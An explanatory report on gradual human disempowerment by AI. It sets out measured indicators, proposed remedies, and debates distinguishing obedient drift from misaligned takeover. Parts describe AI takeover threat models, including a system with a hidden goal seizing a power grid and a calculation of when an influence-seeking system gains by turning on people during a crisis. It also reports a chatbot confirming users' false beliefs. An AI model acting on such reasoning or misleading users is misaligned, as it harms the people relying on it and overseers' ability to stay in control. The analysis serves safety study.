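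Jedlička expects only some people to resist. People whose jobs or friendships depend on AI might defend it, while those who felt it threatened their freedom might organise against it, and the two groups could come into serious conflict. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections might soften job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party could control both the technology and what people say about it. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

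They had anticipated part of this objection. In their view, people may notice and still fail to coordinate, because companies that profit from AI will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Countries that hold back could also fall behind those that don't. They also assume in their list of remedies that people can act. But Jedlička is right that they say little about open conflict.

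Jedlička notes that today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine breakers were. Writers in the American film and television industry, for example, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so resistance is likely to be most effective early, when people have lost little and may see less reason to resist.

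Jedlička concedes that the machine breakers often had little lasting success and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also says events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. His objection is evidence against a smooth decline, but weaker evidence that people would end up with more influence.

### Remedies and doubts

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to start by measuring the problem. Researchers could track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of new laws.

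Governments could also limit AI's influence directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of property, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation. In Korinek and Suh's model, limits on automation can help workers. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation can also raise wages considerably in the model, but the economy gives up a growing fraction of its output.

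That burden is the main reason Kulveit and colleagues doubt such limits would last. The more burdensome a rule is, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that accepts the burden alone may lose influence to one that doesn't. The researchers expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps and to depend on international cooperation.

Cooperation would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how Cold War inspectors measured neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. There is no comparable test for AI. A treaty requiring human control of certain decisions would be especially hard to enforce, because an official who approves whatever an AI system recommends leaves much the same records as one who decides independently.

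Other proposals would give people more influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, laws that people can understand without help, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests while keeping up with other AI systems. A delegate might let its owner's wishes continue to influence decisions, but the owner would have to trust it in negotiations they couldn't follow. Kulveit and colleagues are also unsure whether more direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run.

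The most ambitious proposal in "Gradual Disempowerment" is research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems serving human interests. So far there is no worked-out method for doing this. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a convincing picture of what such a society would look like, or "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

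Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, is more pessimistic about procedural remedies, such as a right to contest AI decisions. These remedies require human experts, whom institutions may have lost by the time they need them. In his simulation, the remedies only delay an irreversible loss of human capacity, which happens after 25 to 35 years instead of 15 to 20. The timings come from equations he wrote himself, so they are poor evidence about real governments. He recommends deliberate inefficiency instead, including protected budgets for long-term planning and some decisions that people must make without relying on AI. These measures would also put institutions at a competitive disadvantage by slowing them down.

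80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* expresses great uncertainty about how likely the danger is and which remedies would help, so it mainly recommends more research. It notes that advanced AI could help people solve the problem if they first avoid AI's other dangers. It also suggests that some versions of disempowerment might be good, with people living happily in a society run by benevolent AI systems. Whether that would count as a catastrophe depends on how much self-government matters and on whether people gave up control deliberately or by accident.

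## What has been measured of human influence so far

People lose influence when what happens depends less on what they want, not whenever they use more AI. Suppose one town council lets an AI system draft all its letters and planning reports but drops a new road when residents object. Another uses AI only for its budget forecast, which no councillor can check or dares to vote against. The second council has lost more influence, although it uses far less AI. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research work therefore measures how much work is delegated, not whether the staff could still change the result.

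To count as gradual disempowerment, a loss of influence also has to last. A council that follows a bad forecast one year and hires an accountant the next has corrected its mistake. Strong evidence would show people failing to change something they once could, and still failing after they noticed and tried again. No published dataset seems to come close to showing this. Researchers have instead measured possible causes, such as a falling share of income, and possible early signs, such as people asking a chatbot to make their decisions.

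### Conversations that hand over a decision

*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) looks for such signs in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is poor scrubland when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above nature. Or it might write a public comment for them that misstates their opinion.

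Disempowerment in this sense differs from losing influence over society. A person who understands their situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered even if nobody listens to them. The researchers accept that this could include a prisoner. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less empowered.

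A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They asked whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, and whether the user was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions. They graded the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic was mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot was severe.

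Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. In a comparison with human graders, the filter kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe, and more than 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of the human grade. The second test is easy to pass, because a grader that always answered "mild" on the four-level scale would be within one level of every human grade except "severe".

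| Finding | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 0.3% | 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

Severe potential to replace a user's moral judgements or decisions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each of the three occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. These rates are low, but people use chatbots very often. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

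The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Claude emphatically agreed with what users already suspected more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. Some users came to believe that the police or intelligence services were watching them, and some ended relationships or prepared public announcements as a result. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

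These people suffered real harm, but the study can't show whether they lost influence over their lives for long. Those who regretted a message had noticed the problem and could write the next one themselves. Most of those who adopted a false belief expressed no regret, so their loss may have lasted longer, but the researchers couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next. They probably missed many harms as a result, since an unhappy user may never come back to say so. They also didn't compare the conversations with what friends, newspapers or fortune-tellers would have told the same people.

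### Why the increase is hard to interpret

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10% of these conversations. Signs of actual harm increased in the summer and fell at the end of the period.

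Users were talking to Claude more about personal matters, but this explains only part of the rise, because the rates also increased within those subjects. Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around that time, but a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump, and the rates climbed over several months.

The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed too. Suppose 1,000 people rate their conversations, 400 of them to complain about basic errors, and 20 of the conversations are worrying. If a better model stops making those errors and the 400 people no longer leave ratings, the worrying share rises from 2% to 3.3% (20/600), although no more people are at risk. The researchers can't rule this out, and they don't attribute the increase to any single cause.

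Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to conversations in which they showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Ratings fell below average only when users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs, and these users often expressed some regret. A company that trained its chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore end up rewarding conversations that mislead people.

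Anthropic's training may not push Claude toward disempowering answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts meant to draw out such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and had a model of the kind used in training pick the best one. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked without it, so it did little to either encourage or correct the problem.

All of this concerns one company's chatbot. Other chatbots behave differently and attract different users, so their rates could be much higher or lower.

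### Workers' share of what the economy produces

If the argument about institutions is right, people will lose leverage when employers stop needing them. One rough indicator is the labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive in pay and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.9% for American businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

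The Bureau of Labor Statistics then changed this figure to 52.8%. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was 53.0%, and that this too was the lowest on record. The two reports are consistent only if the bureau had since raised its second-quarter figure. A change of a tenth or two of a percentage point between quarters therefore means little, but the long decline is clear.

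Workers' share of gross domestic income is a wider measure that covers the whole economy. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that this share was 49.6% in the third quarter. The year 2026 is on track to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

AI can't have caused most of this fall. According to Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*, the labour share in the business sector was still above 64% in 2001. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. So at least seven of the eleven points lost since 2001 had gone years before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Economists blame a mixture of cheaper computing, imports, the growth of a few very productive companies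 and the decline of unions. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that the surprising productivity gains so far also predate AI.

The latest drop has more to do with prices and profits than with people doing less work. The labour share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the second quarter of 2026, the labour cost rose at an annual rate of 1.3% and the price at 7.0%. Starting from the first quarter's 53.7%, this gives

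53.7% × (1.013/1.070)^(1/4) ≈ 53.0%,

which accounts for nearly all of the published fall. Hours worked rose slightly over the same quarter. Corporate profits, meanwhile, reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter, compared with an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. Part of this may come from AI, because companies such as Nvidia earn huge profits from selling the chips. But a chip maker can get rich from the construction of AI before AI has replaced many workers.

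A lower share of income also doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. Hourly pay rose 3.7% over the year to the second quarter, just short of inflation. Some of the income that doesn't go to workers also doesn't reach investors. Texas Border Business cites an estimate that nearly 17 cents of every dollar pays for replacing worn-out equipment and about 10 cents goes to taxes. After allowing for both, the share going to profits, interest and rents has grown from about 17% in 2000 to 22.6%. This is a smaller shift away from workers than the raw labour share suggests.

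People's leverage depends more on whether employers still need them. In September 2026, American employers had 7.5 million open jobs, and 3.4 million workers quit, about twice as many as employers laid off. People don't usually quit in such numbers unless they expect to find other work, so this is good evidence that employers still need workers in general.

The American figures are weaker evidence about what comes next. In Korinek and Suh's wage model, labour's share starts to fall long before wages do. The figures fit the early part of that sequence, but twenty years of imports and weaker unions would explain them at least as well, so we can't use them to judge whether wages will fall later.

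Voters also still seem able to react. Anger about the cost of living helped the Democrats win the midterm elections in November, according to the Hindustan Times. Jason Draho of the bank UBS expects a political backlash if the workers' share keeps falling sharply. If the new Congress tried to raise that share and failed, that failure would be much closer to evidence of disempowerment than the share itself.

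### Fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI

Data on young workers provide better evidence that AI is already changing who gets hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They compared people aged 22 to 25 in occupations that AI could affect strongly, such as customer service, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. After adjusting for changes at each firm, they found that employment in the exposed jobs fell 16% relative to the others.

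Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, uses a simpler measure and puts the gap at 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. For every 100 young people who worked in the exposed occupations in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026. In the less exposed occupations, there were 110. The exposed occupations would also have reached 110 if they had kept pace, and 89 is about 19% less than that. Only about half of the gap comes from jobs that disappeared, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

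Experienced workers show no such gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing the ones they had. Base pay hardly changed. The declines occurred mainly where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or growing where they use it to help with their own work.

The type of knowledge a job requires also seems to matter. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on practice and mentoring. This is roughly what one would expect if language models have learned most written knowledge but much less unwritten knowledge.

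Critics have proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which could have made firms cut hiring in some of the same occupations. Remote work is another possible cause. Jobs done at a computer tend to be both exposed to AI and possible to do from home, and firms whose experienced staff work from home may be reluctant to hire beginners who need to be shown the work.

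The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for interest rates and remote work, and when they leave out technology firms. It also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. Remote work doesn't easily explain the difference between occupations where AI does the task and those where it assists, because both kinds can often be done from home. These are good reasons to think AI is part of the cause.

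But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and the two groups had already begun to diverge somewhat before AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring are still in the same direction, but they now depend more on choices in the analysis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to show how much of the gap AI caused. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. Brookings, a think tank, says research on AI and the labour market is still at a very early stage.

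A graduate who can't find a first job loses income and some bargaining power, which matters a great deal to them. But even if AI caused most of the gap, employers as a whole would still depend on people, though increasingly on experienced ones. That dependence protects human influence only as long as there are experienced people, and future ones can only come from today's beginners. A gap that persisted for ten or fifteen years would therefore be much stronger evidence of a lasting loss of influence than the same gap after three and a half years.

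### Who wins an argument

The best measurements of influence in culture concern persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something harmless. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters among them chose the issues and had weeks to prepare.

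| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching made them wordier but not significantly more persuasive. Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

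Speed explains most of the AI's advantage. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater needed a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong.

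In the fourth experiment, participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6 and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the researchers asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. One conversation with an AI system therefore leaves most people thinking roughly what they thought before. Repeated conversations over months or years could do more, but no participant in these experiments had them.

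The participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and they were paid for it. A campaign would have trouble keeping strangers' attention for that long. The AI argued for whatever position the researchers gave it. A campaign that directed it the same way would gain influence over voters, and the company that built the system could gain even more by deciding which positions it will argue for. In both cases, influence would move from some people to others. People in general would lose influence only if the systems started to choose the positions themselves, or if so much political conversation went through them that votes no longer reflected the voters' own judgement.

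That depends on how much of what people read and hear comes from AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums, and reports of campaigns using it to exchange messages with voters. But even an exact figure for AI's share of posts would be a poor measure of its influence, because one post that changes a minister's mind matters more than a thousand that nobody reads, and because some people use AI only to tidy up their own arguments.

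### Governments and armies

The evidence on governments consists mostly of individual cases. One of the clearest is Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and used automation much simpler than modern AI. A program averaged a person's yearly income across fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits, and treated the difference as a debt. Someone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could therefore appear to have hidden income. Officials had previously checked such mismatches, but under Robodebt recipients had to prove the program wrong.

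The program replaced human judgement in hundreds of thousands of cases, and for several years the people affected could do little about it. But some of them sued, and the government conceded that debts calculated this way were unlawful and agreed to repay the money. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. The loss of influence was serious but temporary, because the courts and the press could still investigate the program without relying on it.

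The best-known military case is harder to verify. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to check targets independently. If the officers' account is right, human approval had become little more than a formality. But commanders could still have ordered slower checks, so people would have been choosing not to use their judgement rather than losing the ability to use it.

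Lesser signs are even harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* mentions that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches, but a politician who reads out a speech written by an assistant may still agree with every word. American military plans to speed up commanders' decisions with AI are evidence of intentions, not of how often a commander has followed the system against their own judgement. Armies keep most such records secret, so we can't tell from the few public cases whether the practice is rare or common.

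### What is still missing

None of these datasets records how often people override an AI system's recommendations, which Boudreaux proposed measuring, or how often they were right to disagree. Companies and public offices could collect both from their own software, ideally with some errors planted in the recommendations.

Testing whether people can take decisions back from AI systems would measure human influence more directly. An agency could switch off an AI system for a week each year and record which decisions its staff could still make, how long they took and how much worse the results were. It could also count how often elected officials ordered a change to an automated process and the change was made. Researchers would need such results from many organisations over several years to distinguish a lasting loss of influence from a temporary disruption.

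Researchers can't tell from single conversations whether a heavy user's judgement gets worse over time. They would have to follow the same users for years, with their consent, and compare them with similar people who use AI less. National accounts also lack the separate figure for AI's share of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues want. Until they include one, changes in the labour share will reflect the effect of AI together with everything else that affects pay and profits.

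| Indicator | Latest value | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (December 2025) | A chatbot sometimes confirms users' false beliefs | Whether the harm lasts, or how other chatbots compare |
| Claude conversations with signs that a user acted against their values | 0.018% (December 2025) | Some people follow a chatbot and regret it | How many never report their regret |
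| Labour share, US businesses outside farming | 53.0% (third quarter of 2026) | Workers get a smaller part of output than in earlier decades | How much AI contributed, or whether employers need people less |
| Workers' share of US gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) | The decline extends to the economy as a whole | Who owns the rest, including workers' own retirement savings |
| Employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | 19% (June 2026) | Firms hire fewer beginners where AI can do the task | How much of the gap AI caused, or whether it will last |
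| Change in opinion after one conversation with AI | 12.9 points at once, 1.9 after 5 to 10 months | AI persuades better than human experts by text | The effect of years of conversations outside an experiment |
| Government and military decisions left to automated systems | A few documented cases | People sometimes approve or enforce results they haven't checked | How common this is |
| Correct and incorrect overrides of AI advice | No comparable figures across organisations | Would show whether human review still changes decisions | Whose interests the final decision serves |

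## Whether these are two paths or one, and what decides between them

A fall in workers' share of income, or a rise in decisions that no person reads, would look much the same whether AI systems were obeying their owners or pursuing their own goals. This can make explicit misalignment hard to tell from gradual disempowerment, and some researchers doubt that the two can be separated at all. The question affects what people should do, because a country that prepares only for disobedient systems will be unprotected if obedient ones can also take society out of human control.

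### Four ways to run an electricity grid

Suppose a country's power companies let AI systems run the grid. The story could continue in four ways:

- **Sudden seizure.** One system has a hidden goal. It works well for years, then cuts off the capital and restores power only when the government gives it control of the army's computers.
- **Slow takeover.** Many systems have goals nobody intended, but none makes a sudden move. Each gains a little more budget and authority every year through good work, until nobody can remove them.
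- **Obedient drift.** Each system does what its company asks. Automated factories outbid households for electricity, and a company that favours households loses its investors. The government depends on the same companies for revenue and defence. Most people want a different outcome, but nobody can bring it about.
- **Revocable delegation.** The systems run everything, but human operators can still take over, and the government has twice ordered changes and got them.

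| Case | Do the systems try to do what their owners want? | Can people still change course? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden seizure | No | No | Explicit misalignment |
| Slow takeover | No | Less each year, then no | Explicit misalignment at a gradual pace |
| Obedient drift | Yes | Less each year, then no | Gradual disempowerment |
| Revocable delegation | Yes | Yes | No failure |

Misaligned systems can also gain influence slowly, so speed doesn't separate the two paths. Kasirzadeh divides risks by speed into decisive and accumulative, which would group a slow takeover by misaligned systems with a gradual drift into human irrelevance under obedient ones. This grouping helps someone watching for early signs, which may be similar in both, but it is less useful for choosing a remedy, since better training could prevent the takeover but not the drift. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization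 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also lists sudden and gradual loss of control separately, but describes each risk by seven features, including whether the harm comes from one system or from the interaction of many. Leading developers typically test for sudden loss of control but not gradual loss.

Delegating work to AI systems, however much, isn't a failure if people can take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people who delegate may still have real decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They call disempowerment permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence, which can be true even of people who are alive and prosperous.

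A legal right to take back control doesn't meet this standard by itself. If hospitals have generator fuel for four days and training enough grid operators would take three months, the government can't realistically switch the systems off, even if the law allows it. But it could start training operators today, so the loss of control isn't yet permanent.

A seizure or a slow takeover is easy to explain if AI systems have the wrong goals and enough power. The obedient drift is harder to explain, because every company in that scenario has an AI system that is trying to help.

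### Could obedient companies work against their own shareholders?

Christiano pressed this point in the comments under Critch's essay about the production web, the story in which automated companies gradually stop serving people. He agreed that a company with an aligned AI chief executive would automate fully and produce as efficiently as its rivals, but argued that its profits would still belong to the shareholders, who could spend them on food and clean air. If these became scarce, the AI executive would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. If it saw competition leading every company towards disaster, it would explain this to the board. Christiano therefore asked when and how the companies in the story would stop serving their shareholders' interests.

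Critch answered with the example of a company whose board meets regularly with its AI executive to correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, and its rivals have stopped holding them. The board therefore tells the AI to act without meetings, even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on this, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The AI has followed its instructions throughout, yet the company has moved away from what its owners want.

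Christiano replied that such an AI would be plainly misaligned. To him, an executive that keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Even without constant supervision, an aligned system wouldn't keep its owners' property from them or take actions it knew would kill them.

They were partly using the word "aligned" differently. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding "nearly aligned" up to "aligned", since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If an AI executive made a million decisions, each with a 99.99% chance of matching the owners' wishes, about a hundred would go against them. Whether those hundred decisions would ruin anyone depends on whether the mistakes build on one another or somebody corrects them. Critch's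 multiplication is a good model only for mistakes that build on one another.

Another commenter suggested the real disagreement was about how hard the checks are. If a small team could do them in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and competition is to blame for the boards skipping them. If they take a large part of the effort that went into training the system, its misalignment is mainly to blame. The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought both failures made the story plausible, and that fixing either would make it much less plausible.

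Humans could therefore gradually become irrelevant even if AI systems stay obedient, but competition between efficient companies would not be enough to cause this. People would also have to fail to reach an agreement that most of them want, and keep failing after they can see the consequences.

### What it costs to look after people

Critch also expected companies whose only plan is to acquire more resources to outgrow those that spend some on people. Christiano thought the advantage was too small to matter. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. The loss is even smaller in a simple model where wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested. The owner keeps

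10,000^((0.95 − 0.99)/0.99) ≈ 0.69

of the original share, a loss of 31%, and is almost 7,000 times richer than at the start. An owner who had to spend half their income on people would keep only about 1% of their share, though they would still be about 100 times richer.

People's basic needs would take up a tiny part of such a huge economy, so in the long run the 95% figure is much more realistic than the 50% one. Critch agreed about the long run but worried about the early years. He imagined two countries whose cultures both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about business efficiency gains ground, too slowly to provoke regulation. That country pulls ahead, and the other lets a similar group grow in order to keep up. Eventually the two groups cooperate better than the two countries do, because it is easier to agree on production than on everything people value.

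Christiano asked for a concrete case. If an American manufacturer shared its methods freely with a Chinese competitor, it would lose money, and competition would eliminate it. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But aligned companies could make the same deal, so such deals don't explain why the companies that ignore people would win.

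The savings example also assumes that owners keep what they save. Christiano pointed out that the most obvious harms of competition come from war and insecure property, and that a country can lose far more in a war than by saving slightly less.

### Advisers that could warn people

Kulveit and colleagues claim that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, because institutions can drift away from human interests even when each system serves its user. One reply is that aligned systems would notice the drift, warn people and help them coordinate.

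Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, made this case in the discussion under Critch's essay. He pointed out that the United States and its allies, together with China, held a large share of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI industry. These powers already regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If AI advisers honestly told their leaders that they and everyone else were going to die, the leaders would have every reason to prevent it, and there were few enough powers to strike a bargain. Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders' own lives are at stake, rather than to climate policy. He concluded that reasonably effective alignment of each system with its user would remove most of the risk, except in a world where tiny firms or countries could match the great powers before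 anyone stopped them.

His argument is much more convincing about extinction than about milder forms of disempowerment. A president who learns that everyone will die by 2045 has a strong motive to act, but might not mind learning that voters will slowly lose their leverage over the government.

Advisers can also be honest and wrong. Another commenter imagined two countries whose AI systems mean well but are bad at military bargaining. The systems commit their countries to automatic retaliation, sincerely assure their leaders that this is the best strategy, and start a war that moves too fast to stop. Shulman expected any AI trusted with nuclear weapons to be good at forecasting such a risk. The commenter was less sure that leaders would check, since they might assume that a system that outperforms them in many fields also does so in this one.

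Even good advice might come too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. AI could speed up the analysis, but leaders would still need time to think, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. Leaders would also have to make some decisions before trustworthy superintelligent advisers existed. For example, an agreement to share power may be feasible only before it is clear who will have the most power.

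Some people might hear the warning and not want to act on it. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, uses "successionism" for the acceptance of machines as humanity's replacement. He expects 1–10% of people to tolerate this knowingly, some out of short-sightedness or greed and others because they think humanity deserves it. He believes more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel this way, though this is his impression from talking to hundreds of colleagues, not a survey result. Obedient AI would serve these people too, so he thinks technical work on obedience can't solve the problem.

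A commenter on Critch's essay replied that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On this view, the harder problem is getting them to recognize the danger and agree on a response. AI could help with both, and a gradual decline would leave more time to use it.

### How a slow decline could end in force

Shulman had earlier objected that even the slow scenarios in *What failure looks like* would end with AI systems in control of automated armies.

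Christiano agreed that this was an important part of his story about influence-seeking systems. In his other story, where AI pursues measurable stand-ins for what people want, he expected developers to build systems that really do avoid killing people, at least for a while. A takeover might follow within about a year, but he wanted to draw attention to the period before it, when people could still change the outcome.

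Shulman also doubted that a half-aligned world could last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, unless they had lost the power to do so, in which case they would go on to lose almost everything else. If he is right, slow decline is a stage that leads either to recovery or to a takeover. Christiano has since moved closer to this view, saying that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the pursuit of measurable goals would become permanent.

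His account of a correlated failure, in which many automated systems break down or turn against people at once, explains how dependence could turn into a takeover. An influence-seeking system behaves well as long as misbehaving would cost it more than it gained. Suppose its influence is worth 10 to it if it keeps cooperating. If it helps cause a breakdown and people never recover, its influence will be worth 15. If people do recover, they will remove it and it gets 0. With r as the chance of recovery, the system gains by misbehaving when

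15 × (1 − r) > 10,

which means when r is below one third.

While factories still have manual controls and staff who can use them, r might be 90%. Misbehaviour would then be worth only 1.5 on average, so the system has good reason to cooperate. As the staff retire and companies remove the controls, r falls. A war or a large cyberattack temporarily lowers it further, so Christiano expected the catastrophe to come during such a crisis. The crisis lowers r for every system at once, so many could turn on people at the same time without having agreed to.

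The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police the others. In the example, a system whose influence was already worth 14 would gain from a breakdown only if r were below 1/15, or about 7%. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied by citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves with little coordination. Ngo later became more sceptical of the scenario, pointing out that Christiano doesn't say whether the failing systems would have to include armies or basic infrastructure, or what would make a shock impossible to recover from. Without those details, how close any country is to the danger is hard to judge.

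Dependence on AI systems is dangerous even if none of them has a hidden goal. If nobody knows how to run a power grid by hand, people would have as much trouble restoring it after a software fault as after sabotage by a misaligned system. Keeping the manual controls therefore protects against accidents as well as misaligned systems.

### What would favour each path

The faster AI improves, the more the danger lies in hidden goals. If AI went from useful to far beyond human ability within a few months, companies and governments would have little time to reorganise around it, and a misaligned system might cause a catastrophe from inside a single laboratory. Slower progress gives developers more time to find and fix bad goals, but it also lets people hand over more of their work to AI. Gradual disempowerment still isn't inevitable, because people also have more time to pass laws and change institutions.

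If an interpretability tool could find 99% of hidden goals and every developer used it, seizures and slow takeovers would become much rarer. It would find no hidden goals in the obedient drift, because the grid systems there sell electricity to the highest bidder on their owners' instructions. Even a perfect explanation of how a system set the new price would give no bargaining power to a household that can't afford it.

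Interpretability could still help such a household indirectly. Voters could rely more on an AI adviser if independent experts had checked its goals, and two countries that both allowed inspections could verify that each other's systems would keep to an agreement. But somebody would still need the power to make and enforce the agreement. Reliable detection could even speed up gradual disempowerment, since companies will delegate more to systems they have good reason to trust.

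Property helps people keep their influence only if they can enforce their rights as owners. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run but people would have to own. It could hold property and sign contracts, and a digital certificate would tie each of its actions to the company and so to an identifiable owner. But Arbel and colleagues expect these companies to adopt their AI managers' goals, which may differ from the owners' goals. The owners would therefore need to be able to dismiss the managers, with the backing of courts and police.

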